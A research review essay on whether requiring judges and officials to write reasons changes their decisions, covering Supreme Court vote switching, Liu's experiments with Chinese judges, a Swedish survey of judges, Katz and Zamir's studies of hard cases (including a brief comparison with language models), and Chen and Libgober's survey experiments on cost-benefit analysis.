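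Alito evidently had no trouble writing the opinion. Barrett and Jackson may have seen in his draft a consequence of their conference vote that they had not considered, or they may have agreed with the result but objected to how far he took it. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, and the justices' own papers will probably stay closed for years. Biskupic says assigned authors rarely lose the majority, but that it happened to Alito twice that term.

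In 2012 the journalist Jan Crawford, citing two sources, reported that Chief Justice John Roberts had voted in conference to strike down a central part of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and later switched to uphold it. Black and Johnson (2018), in *Behind the Velvet Curtain*, use the case to illustrate how little outsiders can learn about a switched vote without the conference notes.

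### How often justices switch

J. Woodford Howard's *On the Fluidity of Judicial Choice* (1968) started the research on this subject. Some political scientists had adopted the attitudinal model, in which a justice's votes follow from personal policy preferences. Howard asked how far anyone could infer those preferences from a published vote if colleagues had influenced it. He suggested that justices might change position out of loyalty to the institution, to present a united front, or because they were new and had not yet settled their views. He was at least as interested in changes to opinions as in changes to votes.

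Hagle and Spaeth (1991) pointed out in *Voting Fluidity and the Attitudinal Model of Supreme Court Decision Making* that Howard had not measured how much of the switching conflicted with the model. They took up the question for the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren, using the docket books in which three justices had recorded conference votes. Their sample contained 1,793 cases. They left out justices who moved from dissent to the majority, reasoning that such justices probably have different motives from those who move the other way. They also left out 89 cases in which the original majority broke up and the side that had lost in conference won. *Lee* would belong in this group. The 89 cases are about 5% of the Warren Court's argued cases, or slightly less, depending on how the exclusions are counted.

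The most cited figures come from *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court* (Maltzman and Wahlbeck, 1996), which covers 1969 to 1985. At least one justice changed position in 36.6% of cases, and justices switched 7.5% of their votes. Both figures describe the same switches, but the first is higher because one switched vote is enough for a case to be counted.

A little arithmetic shows that these switches tend to come in groups. If nine justices each had a 7.5% chance of switching, independently of one another, the share of cases with at least one switch would be

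1 − (1 − 0.075)⁹ ≈ 50%.

The actual share was well below that, so the switches must have been concentrated in fewer cases. Cases with any switch had about 1.8 switches on average (9 × 0.075 / 0.366). Some cases may have been hard enough to make several justices doubt their votes, or several justices may have reacted to the same draft.

The majority opinion also has only one assigned author, so most switches must come from other justices. Authors would account for one switch in nine if they switched as often as each of their colleagues, and for 27% if they switched three times as often. Some of the other justices would be writing dissents or separate opinions, but many would only be reading drafts.

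In *Inside the Taft Court*, Cushman used the docket books of Pierce Butler and Harlan Fiske Stone to examine 117 major cases from the 1920s. By far the most common change was from a dissent or a pass in conference to a vote with the eventual majority. James McReynolds did this most often in the major cases, though he was famously bad-tempered and seems unlikely to have switched to please his colleagues. Contrary to Howard's suggestion, Cushman found no sign that newcomers switched more than their seniors.

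Cushman's *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) also found frequent switching in 62 major decisions from the 1934 to 1936 terms. He attributes the Court's comparatively high rate of unanimity in those years to a norm that justices who lost in conference should accept the majority's judgment. McReynolds and Butler, reputedly two of the Court's most stubborn conservatives, did so most often. *The Hughes Court Docket Books*, which covers the 1937 to 1940 terms, adds many previously unknown changes.

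### Why these counts do not measure the effect of drafting

A justice who loses in conference and then joins the majority may not have changed her mind. She may think that a lone dissent would do no good, or that the Court should be unanimous. This seems to have been the usual kind of switch on the Taft and Hughes Courts, so a high rate of switching in those years mainly reflects customs about dissent. These switches were common for reasons unrelated to how easy the majority opinion was to write.

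In some cases, the votes make a justice's motive for switching clear. *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* examines cases in which the justices split three ways between upholding a lower court's decision, overturning it and sending the case back, with no majority for any option. At least one justice then voted for a result that was not her first choice so that the Court could issue a judgment, which she could do without finding a flaw in any argument.

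Maltzman and Wahlbeck favour a strategic explanation for most switches on the Burger Court, in which justices use their votes to influence the rule that the Court lays down. For example, a justice might vote for a police department in conference because she thinks one particular search was lawful, then find that the majority's draft would allow searches of nearly every car. If the draft's author will not narrow it, the justice may do better to join the other side in exchange for an opinion that forbids this search but few others. A justice in the minority might likewise join the majority in return for a narrower opinion. Both justices switch because their options have changed, while their preferences stay the same.

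They tested this with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a switch vary with several possible influences at once. The influences tested were strategic policy considerations, uncertainty about the issues, the chief justice's interest in protecting his prerogatives, and other institutional pressures. Strategic considerations mattered most. Uncertainty and institutional pressure explained switches only in limited instances.

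This counts somewhat against the idea that drafting is a common cause of switching, because a justice who finds she can't justify her vote in a written opinion would probably look uncertain in the data. But the evidence is indirect. None of the influences tested was the failure of a draft, and an effect confined to the one justice who writes for the majority would be hard to see in an average over all nine. Strategy and honest persuasion are also difficult to tell apart, because a justice who shares an author's general outlook is more likely both to gain from joining his opinion and to find it convincing.

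Claims that justices switched votes for strategic reasons need checking, as do claims that drafting changed their minds. Historians have often claimed that Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes switched his vote in major cases to turn 5–4 decisions into more respectable 6–3 ones. Cushman checked the docket books and found little support for this.

Another problem is that the chief justice assigns the opinion only when he is in the majority, which gives him a reason to vote with the majority in conference even if he disagrees with it. Burger had a reputation for doing this. If a chief justice votes that way and later dissents, the records show a switch even though his view never changed. Also, if Burger did prefer to give opinions to the least persuaded member of his majority, his authors would have been more likely than their colleagues to switch even if writing had no effect.

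Colleagues can influence a justice over years as well as within a case. *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* (2007) compares justices' votes in successive cases about police searches and confessions, and finds that they were more likely to reverse their earlier positions in the term after a new colleague arrived. Tom Clark, one of its examples, wrote in 1954 that he was following a precedent "with great reluctance", then wrote the opinion overruling it in 1961. Kennedy also reversed his position, casting the fifth vote to allow the death penalty for juveniles in 1989 and voting to forbid it in 2005. Totenberg reports that he now says he was "simply wrong" the first time. These changes happened between cases, so they do not appear in counts of switches between conference and decision. But a justice whose views are shifting over years may change her mind during a particular case,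 and if she is writing the opinion, the change will look like an effect of drafting.

### What record would isolate it

The best evidence that drafting changes votes would be switches by assigned authors before any colleague had replied to a draft. Such switches would rule out bargaining over the text and most cases of giving way to the majority, since the author starts out in the majority. Identifying them would require the dates of the conference, the assignment, the first circulated draft, the first reply and the switch. *Garcia* comes close to meeting this standard. In *Lee* the dates of the conference and the memo are public, but it is unclear who had seen Kennedy's first draft before he abandoned it.

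Justices also change their minds when they are not writing, so a count of authors' switches would still need a comparison. The natural comparison is with the other members of the same majority over the same weeks. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 1,000 cases decided 5–4 in conference, 40 authors switched sides before circulating a draft, and 40 of the 4,000 other majority votes were switched in the same period. The rates would be 4% for authors and 1% for the others, and drafting might explain the difference of three percentage points.

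It might also explain less than that, because the chief justice may have chosen authors who were already wavering. Conference notes could help test this because, as Black and Johnson point out, they record what the justices said, whereas docket sheets usually record only votes to affirm or reverse. In Blackmun's notes on a 1989 flag-burning case, for example, O'Connor calls the case unpleasant and Scalia says that it makes him sick. A researcher could use such remarks to identify the hesitant justices in each majority, then compare those who had to write the opinion with those who did not. Blackmun would count as hesitant from the start in *Garcia*, because he said he could go either way.

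Doubts that justices keep to themselves are harder to account for. A justice who changes her mind while writing the opinion has to tell her colleagues, because they are waiting for it. A justice who isn't writing can have the same doubts in the same week and not mention them until a draft arrives, when her switch will look like a reaction to the draft. The comparison would therefore make authors seem more changeable than they are. Correcting for this would require every member of the majority to vote again just before the first draft circulated, which the Court does not do.

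A justice who cannot write an opinion may hand it back, but opinions are also reassigned for reasons unrelated to the verdict. The Taft Court's docket books record cases that moved from one author to another, and Cushman found that Chief Justice William Howard Taft often took opinions away from Willis Van Devanter because Van Devanter wrote so slowly.

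## An experiment in which Chinese judges wrote reasons before deciding

An experiment that randomly assigns some judges to write reasons can give better evidence of the effect of writing than records of switched votes, which don't show how a justice would have voted without an opinion to write. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports such an experiment with serving judges in China. Liu tested whether writing reasons before deciding makes judges less likely to punish a defendant for something irrelevant to the case. He first reported the experiment in his doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), which includes the case materials and the results for each group.

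### The driver and the stolen bribe

The participants were 145 judges from Zhejiang province who were taking short courses at a judges' college in Hangzhou in September 2016. Their average age was about 34, and roughly two thirds worked in local courts. They took part during class on their own laptops, tablets and phones.

Liu adapted the case from several real ones that Chinese judges had decided in different ways. Two men armed with iron drills smash the windows of a woman's car as she leaves her garage. They take a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and flee on a motorcycle driven by a third man. She chases them in her car and knocks them down, killing one of them. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which meant acquittal, and excessive self-defence, which meant a conviction for manslaughter. They then gave a sentence in years.

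About half the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so Liu treated it as irrelevant to whether she had acted in self-defence. He took the idea for this manipulation from Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2014), who found that judges' feelings about a litigant influenced their rulings.

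In Study 1, some judges decided as soon as they were ready. Before deciding, others had to write down the legal and factual reasons that might justify an acquittal, then those that might justify a conviction. Study 2 added judges who did not have to write anything but had to wait one minute before deciding. The instructions suggested they use the time to reread the case and consider it carefully. Each of these three conditions had versions with and without the bribe, which made six groups of 20 to 27 judges.

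| Procedure | Convicted, bribe mentioned | Convicted, no bribe mentioned | Mean sentence, bribe mentioned | Mean sentence, no bribe mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 70.8% | 55.6% | 2.04 years | 0.74 years |
| Write reasons first | 57.1% | 60.0% | 0.96 years | 0.62 years |
| Wait one minute first | 61.9% | 47.6% | 0.98 years | 0.65 years |

Among judges who decided directly, the bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Among those who wrote reasons first, it added about four months, which could easily be chance. The effect fell from about 0.9 within-group standard deviations to about 0.3. Writing made little difference to judges who had not read about the bribe, so it seems to have removed most of the extra punishment without making judges more lenient in general.

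To know whether writing reduced the bias, though, we have to compare the two gaps with each other:

(2.04 − 0.74) − (0.96 − 0.62) = 0.96 years.

The standard error of this estimate is 0.53 years, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two years to a very slight increase. The published article's abstract describes the judges who wrote first as "significantly less affected". In the dissertation, the direct test of that claim is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

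The evidence on convictions is weaker. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and lowered it by 3 points among those who wrote first, but neither difference was statistically significant. The effect was mainly on how severely judges punished the woman, which is a change in outcome, but the results do not establish that writing leads judges to acquit someone they would otherwise have convicted.

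### Writing before any vote

Liu assigned the writing at random, unlike a chief justice choosing an author, so the judges who wrote should not have been more hesitant than the others, except by chance. The judges also had no colleagues to bargain with. Because the two versions of the case differed only in the bribe, Liu could measure the effect of that one difference, which a researcher can't do with a judge's memoir or a docket book.

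The experiment also differs from an appeal, where judges vote before drafting the reasons. Liu's judges had no vote to defend when they started writing, although some had probably made up their minds while reading. The result therefore supports having judges write before they vote, but the experiment did not test whether drafting after a vote, as Kennedy did, would have reduced the effect of the bribe.

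Another difference is that these judges argued both sides. An opinion defends one result, so writing it reveals a problem only if the defence fails. A judge who has to list reasons for acquittal must look for them even if she is satisfied with her case for conviction. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found a similar benefit outside law. When they asked car experts to consider opposing reasons before valuing a car, the experts' valuations depended less on a price they had been given beforehand.

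In an earlier experiment, run in May 2016 with other judges at the same college, Liu directly compared giving reasons before the decision with giving them after it. In the case the judges decided, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hits someone, who then spends 56 days in hospital and loses a great deal of income. The law called for full compensation, but sympathy might lead a judge to award less. All the judges had to give both reasons and an award. Of the 37 who gave their reasons first, 24 awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave the award first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan in the first group and 138,000 yuan in the second.

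This experiment is the closest human counterpart to the one in which Chen and colleagues reversed the order of reasons and scores in GPT models. It is also stronger evidence than the robbery case that order can change the outcome, since the difference in full awards was highly significant (p = 0.003). Judges who wrote their reasons after deciding were more confident in their awards (69% against 56%). Liu suspects that they were rationalising, persuading themselves of what they had already decided. However, these judges recorded the award before they started writing, so the experiment does not show what would happen if judges made a provisional decision and reconsidered it after drafting their reasons.

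### Reasons or extra time

In Study 2, the bribe added about as much to the sentence after a compulsory one-minute wait as it did after writing, so judges may not need to write to reduce its effect. Waiting reduced the effect of the bribe by 0.97 years compared with deciding directly (standard error 0.59). Liu infers that writing works by making judges deliberate, but admits that the evidence is not conclusive.

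Writing reasons may work simply by slowing judges down. Judges who decided directly took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284 and those who wrote reasons took 322. The case remained on the screen throughout, so both slower groups had more time to reread it. But the judges who waited may have been composing reasons in their heads, in which case thinking of reasons could matter even without writing them down.

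One result suggests that writing reasons had more effect than waiting. The bribe still raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points among judges who waited, almost as much as among those who decided directly. But this is weak evidence, because the groups were so small that each judge accounts for four or five points.

A better test would have another group write for just as long about something other than reasons, such as a summary of the facts. Liu came fairly close to this in another of his May experiments, about a man who had left his estate to his mistress instead of his wife. Before deciding, some judges had to explain a difficult term from German property law that was unrelated to the dispute. Of the 40 judges asked to explain the term, 27 upheld the will, compared with 17 of the 37 who were not asked (p = 0.056). If that result is real, a short legal exercise may be enough to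 make judges think more formally, even if they don't write reasons for their decision. But the result is borderline, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many findings about this sort of priming.

The experiments give less support to the idea that writing works by making judges think of their readers. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions, and found no effect on verdicts or awards. The test was weak, because the students would not know who the judges were.

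Instructing judges to follow the plain meaning of the legal text also reduced the effect of sympathy in one experiment, according to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*.

### Less bias and better verdicts

A judge who gave every driver in the robbery case five years in prison would be unaffected by the bribe, but her sentences could still be wrong. Liu had no correct sentence to compare the judges' answers with, and courts had disagreed about similar cases. His judges still disagreed after writing reasons. Among those who had not read about the bribe, 60% convicted and 40% acquitted.

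One could also argue that the bribe was relevant. A judge might think that people have less right to use force to recover money they obtained through crime, or that the woman gave chase because she was afraid the bribe would come to light. If either consideration is legitimate, some of the extra 1.3 years was not bias, and writing reasons may have led judges to neglect something they should have considered.

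Liu gave the judges a second case to check that writing did not make them ignore facts in general. In it, a waiter whose wages are three months late steals 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Half the judges read that he had recently left prison after serving ten months for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided directly, 1.01 when they wrote first and 0.85 when they waited. Judges who wrote reasons still appear to have given weight to a fact that should count.

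This is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison between writing and deciding directly has a standard error of half a year. Writing could have reduced the effect of the earlier conviction by about a year, which is as much as it seemed to reduce the effect of the bribe. Also, while judges in the robbery case wrote reasons for both verdicts, those in the theft case explained only why the sentence they were going to give was appropriate, so they may have chosen it before they started writing.

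This difference might also explain why writing reduced judges' confidence from 72% to 64% in the robbery case but raised it from 70% to 76% in the theft case, although the increase was only marginally significant. Liu's explanation is that judges were questioning a biased first reaction in the robbery case and had none to question in the theft case. But it may be that people become less sure when they argue both sides and surer when they argue only one. If so, one-sided writing would be a poorer safeguard, especially as Liu and Li (2019) found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* that judges may use various legal techniques to justify a biased result.

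### The Swedish pilot

In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) also had judges argue both sides before answering, but found a much smaller effect. They sent a paper questionnaire to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public appointed to decide cases alongside the professionals. They analysed replies from 239 professionals and 372 lay judges.

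The questionnaire described a man charged with assault outside a cinema in Malmö, who claimed self-defence. A witness, "Tony T", had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to say whether this counted against Tony T's credibility not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly. In half of the conditions, they first had to write down why the conviction would affect his credibility and why it would not.

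Among professional judges, 76% of those who answered directly and 79% of those who wrote reasons said the conviction did not matter at all. Seven of the 143 who answered directly thought it clearly or strongly relevant, compared with none of the 96 who wrote reasons. Among lay judges, 63% of those who answered directly and 61% of those who wrote reasons said it did not matter.

Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reasons led professional judges to treat the conviction as less relevant, and a 38% probability that it had the same effect on lay judges. Since 50% would mean no evidence either way, they regard the 87% as weak evidence at best. *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on the same data, described the results as broadly negative. Zenker and colleagues found much stronger evidence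 that lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professionals did, whether or not they wrote reasons.

The effect may have been small because there was little bias to remove. Most judges already thought the conviction irrelevant, so few could move further. Zenker and colleagues also had no independent measure of bias. Every judge read about the conviction, so they could not compare the results with those for an otherwise identical witness who had a clean record. They assumed that giving the conviction less weight was an improvement, but a serious crime may be evidence of how much a witness respects the law.

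The groups may not have been comparable either. Judges could choose whether to return the questionnaire, and more of the professionals who replied were in the group with the shorter task. The researchers also excluded those who were asked for reasons but gave none. The judges who remained in the writing group may therefore have been more patient or had more free time than the others. Liu's judges were less free to opt out, though six of the 145 are missing from his figures on convictions.

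### A page of facts and a full docket

*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, describes a trade-off between ruling out other explanations and staying close to what happens in court. Researchers often can't randomise how courts treat real litigants without acting unfairly, so they use invented cases, which leave out most of a judge's work. In the robbery case, judges didn't have to listen to lawyers, find the relevant law or decide which witnesses to believe. Their materials took up less than a page and quoted one clause of the criminal code, which appeared when they were asked for a sentence.

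The judges also had no legal sources to check, although Chinese judges consult them when they can. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, ran a more realistic experiment in which judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, even though China prohibits them from citing those cases as the basis for a judgment. Writing reasons could therefore have a larger effect in a real court than it did in the robbery case, because it could prompt judges to check the law again.

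Writing reasons could also have less effect on appellate judges than it had in the experiment. The judges who decided directly spent less than three and a half minutes on the case. If another minute or two is enough to remove most of the effect of the bribe, an appellate judge who has weeks to think may get the same benefit without writing anything. The experiment may be a better guide to rulings that judges make quickly, such as bail decisions.

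Liu argues that an artificial case makes emotion easier to ignore, and that judges who know they are being studied will try harder to follow the law. Both points suggest that the bribe might have had more influence in a real trial, but neither shows how much of that influence writing reasons would remove. Judges' writing habits may also matter. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* describes some Chinese judgments as giving a conclusion without explaining it. Judges used to writing that way might gain more from having to give reasons than judges who always give them.

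### The missing replication

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the robbery experiment with different judges. Liu wanted further studies before drawing any policy conclusions. His May experiment points in the same direction, but it used a different case and compared a different pair of procedures. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, mention several earlier studies of reason-giving and bias in judges, but their own experiment concerns departures from formal legal rules.

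Evidence from people who are not judges suggests that any benefit of giving reasons will depend on the bias. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) gave policy questions to a nationally representative sample of citizens. Having to give reasons made people pay more attention to the size of the costs and benefits, but did almost nothing to stop them favouring a policy because their own party supported it. Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure works only if it disrupts the thinking that produces a particular bias. Giving reasons might therefore reduce the effect of dislike for a corrupt official without reducing the effect of political loyalty.

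If the true reduction is 0.96 years and sentences vary as much as they did in Zhejiang, a replication of Study 1 would need about 230 judges across the four groups, compared with Liu's 97, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. It would need more if the true effect is smaller, as often happens when the first estimate comes from a small sample. Adding a group of judges who write a summary of the facts instead of reasons would increase the number further.

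## An experiment on reasons and departures from the legal rule

The judges in Liu's robbery case were supposed to ignore the bribe because it had nothing to do with self-defence. Other facts are harder to set aside because they affect what would be fair, even though the legal rule makes no allowance for them. Suppose a statute gives people thirty days to appeal against the loss of a disability benefit, but the agency tells a claimant by letter that she has sixty. She appeals on day forty, and the agency asks the court to reject the appeal as late. The rule favours the agency, but most people would feel it was unjust to reject her appeal when she had met the deadline the agency gave her.

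Katz and Zamir call cases with this kind of tension "hard cases" and cases without it "easy cases". Their 2025 article reports four experiments on whether having to give reasons changes the inclination to depart from the rule in hard cases. They pre-registered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data. They note that writing, and the accountability that comes with it, is usually expected to lead to more careful thought and stricter adherence to the law. According to them, no earlier study had tested this.

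Katz and Zamir's experiments also tested two possible effects of precedent, and whether giving reasons alters them. A court that excuses the misled claimant this year may make it easier for someone who forgot the deadline to ask for the same treatment next year. Conversely, a court that has just enforced the deadline against the forgetful person may find it harder to excuse the misled one.

The article's abstract states these questions but not the answers. The same researchers' next project, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments using short written cases. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". So requiring reasons did change people's decisions, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, or whether people moved towards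 the legal rule or away from it.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. If the instruction determines the verdict this strongly, asking for reasons can have little further effect.

### Why reasons could push either way

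A judge who rules for the agency can justify her decision just by quoting the thirty-day limit. To rule for the claimant, she needs some authority that lets a court excuse a late appeal, and if she can't find one, she can't write an opinion that supports the ruling. Some judges would then follow the rule because it is easier to defend, even if they still think it gives the wrong result.

But writing could also lead a judge away from the rule. The judge has to set out the facts, including the agency's letter, and tell a claimant who followed the letter's instructions why she loses. In doing so, the judge might notice that the thirty days run from "proper notice" and decide that a letter with the wrong deadline is not proper notice. A judge who did not have to write reasons might apply the deadline without questioning it.

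In Liu's case of the man rushing his wife to hospital, judges who gave reasons first more often awarded the full compensation the law required, which is some evidence for the first possibility.

The direction may also depend on which decisions require reasons. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) studied a US federal purchasing rule that required officials to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only if the contract was worth more than a threshold set by statute. Stiglitz used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in decisions affected by a new rule with the change in unaffected decisions. The requirement substantially increased the probability that officials opened contracts to competition, which was the statute's aim.

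The result is more persuasive than answers to a questionnaire because real officials were spending public money. Stiglitz also found that sophisticated entities sorted themselves around the threshold, which suggests that the requirement mattered to them. But an official might hold a competition just to avoid writing a justification. Likewise, requiring judges to give reasons only when they depart from a rule might reduce departures without making judges think harder about them.

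### A fault or a virtue

People will disagree more deeply about how to treat the claimant than about whether to ignore the bribe in Liu's case. Suppose a judge initially favors the claimant but rules for the agency after writing reasons. People who think that only the legislature should make exceptions will say she corrected a mistake, while people who think that courts should avoid serious injustice will say she made one. They could agree on all of an experiment's results and still disagree about whether giving reasons had helped.

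Whether a consideration counts as bias can depend on the question before the judge. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz describes an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie in which judges decided whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport amounted to forging an identification document. Half the judges read that the defendant had entered the country to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The others read that he had come to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. His motive might be relevant to his sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the passport was forged, so Katz counts its influence on that question as bias.

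By the same reasoning, the agency's mistake might be irrelevant to when the thirty days ended, but it would still be a good reason to want an exception. A judge who pretends the appeal was on time reaches the same verdict as a judge who openly makes an exception, but only the first has let sympathy distort her reading of the rule.

Easy cases can help show whether giving reasons improves decisions. Suppose judges excuse late appeals from 50% of claimants whom the agency misled and 10% of those who forgot. If giving reasons cuts the rate for claimants who forgot to 2% and leaves the other rate unchanged, nearly everyone should welcome the change, because judges are reserving the exception for people with some claim to it. If it instead cuts the rate for misled claimants to 42% and leaves the other unchanged, opinions will differ. An experiment that included only hard cases would miss the drop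 among claimants who forgot. The effect of a hard-case precedent on a later easy case matters for the same reason. If giving reasons stops an exception from spreading to people who don't deserve it, supporters and opponents of the original exception can both approve.

In *AI and the Law*, an outline of research on legal decisions by AI systems, Katz proposes accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness as measures for cases that lack a single correct answer. These measures can conflict. A court that always enforced the deadline would be perfectly consistent but completely insensitive to what the agency had told the claimant. The models that Katz and Zamir tested in 2026 had a milder version of this problem, since their answers varied far less than people's and took less account of the circumstances.

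### Written reasons and cost-benefit analysis

If people choose one health programme when its results are described as lives saved, and another when the same results are described as deaths, the wording is affecting their choice when it shouldn't, whichever programme is better. Chen and Libgober tested this effect, known as gain–loss framing, in one of three survey experiments on administrative procedures. Since 1946, US law has required agencies to state the basis for their regulations, and presidents since Ronald Reagan have required cost-benefit analysis of major ones. Chen and Libgober wanted to know which biases each requirement would reduce.

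Their analysis covers about 7,800 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. In the framing experiment, people chose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a riskier one. In another, they read about a highway bill attributed at random to their own party or the opposing one. The last concerned a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. The researchers expected people to show scope insensitivity, a bias that would lead them to support the scheme about equally in both versions.

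Some people answered immediately. Others first had to explain their views in a few sentences, do a cost-benefit calculation, or both. For the highway bill, the calculation began with how much they would pay to shorten a trip by half an hour. They multiplied this by 10 billion, the total number of such savings, and subtracted the project's cost of $15 billion, so the benefit exceeded the cost for anyone who valued the saving at more than $1.50. The instructions made clear that they could ignore the result. People not assigned the calculation did it after choosing, which reduced the risk that the extra work would make more people drop out of some groups than others.

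| Influence on the choice | Change after giving reasons | Change after cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (gains or losses) | 4.4 points weaker (t = 1.05) | 9.5 points weaker (t = 2.26) |
| Party behind the bill | Almost none (t = 0.01) | 10.9 points weaker (t = 3.90) |
| Number of jobs created | 10.1 points stronger (t = 1.92) | 5.3 points stronger (t = 1.00) |

The t-statistic is the size of an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are usually considered statistically significant. A weaker effect is an improvement for the first two influences, but a stronger one is better for the number of jobs, because people should care how many jobs a scheme creates.

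The party result is the clearest. Among people who did not do the calculation first, support for the highway bill was 29.7 percentage points higher when it came from their own party. Doing the calculation first reduced this gap to 18.8 points, while writing reasons made no difference. If the estimate for reasons was about as precise as the one for the calculation, the experiment was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about five or six points, which is less than a fifth of the original gap.

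The framing result is less clear. People who only wrote reasons were 3.7 points more sensitive to the wording than people who did neither task, and people who only did the calculation were 2.0 points less sensitive. Doing both cut the effect of the wording from 26.8 points to 12.9. Perhaps people need to write about a calculation before they take it seriously, but the evidence that the two tasks work better together falls just short of significance (t = 1.86).

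Writing reasons had its largest effect on scope insensitivity. Chen and Libgober call this evidence strong, which somewhat overstates a t-statistic of 1.92, although the result becomes significant when they adjust for people's backgrounds. They also acknowledge that there is no benchmark for how much more support 2,500 jobs should attract than 500, so we can say that people who wrote reasons responded more to the numbers, but not that they responded by the right amount.

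Chen and Libgober tentatively suggest that party loyalty affects careful thinking as well as first reactions. Someone who wants to support her party's bill can write that the country needs better roads, and someone who wants to oppose the other party's bill can write that the government spends too much. Both have given a reason without questioning their loyalty. The calculation requires a number, which directs attention to what the bill would achieve.

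Many people made errors in the calculation, yet the party effect fell at least as much among those whose answers were inconsistent as among those whose answers made sense. This comparison is only suggestive because the subgroups were smaller, but it fits the idea that the question itself reduced the party effect by making people think about costs and benefits. For crop insurance, by contrast, only people whose calculations made sense gave more support to the scheme with more jobs.

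### When a duty to give reasons makes a difference

Having to give reasons seems most likely to change a decision when it makes people consider something they would otherwise have missed. It has less effect when they can easily find a respectable reason for what they already want. Chen and Libgober cite a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that reaches a similar conclusion about accountability. People who know they must justify a decision to an unknown audience do no better if the extra attention doesn't help them think of a new way to solve the problem, and they may do worse if one option is easier to defend.

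This may explain why different instructions produce different results. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) substantially reduced the influence of party labels on people's assessments of an energy law by asking them to be even-handed and warning them that they would have to justify their judgment. Chen and Libgober asked only for a few sentences, with no requirement to consider the other side. Christensen and Moynihan (2020) found that asking politicians for justifications increased their motivated reasoning, perhaps because experienced politicians are practiced at finding considerations that make inconvenient data seem less important.

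A general instruction to give reasons may have little effect on the late appeal, because a judge who sympathises with the claimant can write about fairness and one who dislikes exceptions can write about certainty. Asking her which provision allows a court to excuse a late appeal would be more like asking for the cost-benefit calculation, because she can't answer with a general remark. It would also favour the rule, since she would need authority to make an exception but not to refuse one. It would be more balanced to also ask her what purpose the deadline serves and whether enforcing it here would serve that purpose. No one has tested these questions, so this is a guess based on experiments on other decisions.

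### What people who are not judges can show

Most of Chen and Libgober's participants had presumably never written a regulation, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. The researchers nonetheless think that procedures would probably affect officials in much the same way. They cite a 2020 review by Joshua Kertzer of paired experiments on political elites and ordinary people. Only 12% of those experiments found effects of different sizes in the two groups, and only 2% found effects in opposite directions.

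Legal decisions seem to be different. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same detailed case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students at elite American law schools, varying the applicable law and how sympathetic one of the parties was. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, whereas the students followed the law regardless of sympathy. The two groups also looked through the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons.

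An experiment on reasons that used only such students could easily mislead researchers. If the students already follow the law, writing reasons can't make them follow it much more closely, and the researchers might conclude that writing has no effect. The same task might have a large effect on judges, who follow the law less closely to begin with. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that we can plausibly learn about real judging only from fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges.

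Judges don't all behave alike, so a result from one group deciding one kind of case may not apply to another. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges fifty minutes to decide a realistic car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Laypeople and lawyers also differed in Katz's experiments. The 300 laypeople favoured the more sympathetic party in all four cases they read, and the 339 legal practitioners did so in two.

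Experiments with laypeople are still useful for testing general claims about how people think. The highway experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that writing reasons always weakens the influence of loyalty. We can't use it to estimate how often a judge would enforce an unfair deadline, because that also depends on her training, the authorities she can cite and whether a higher court might reverse her.

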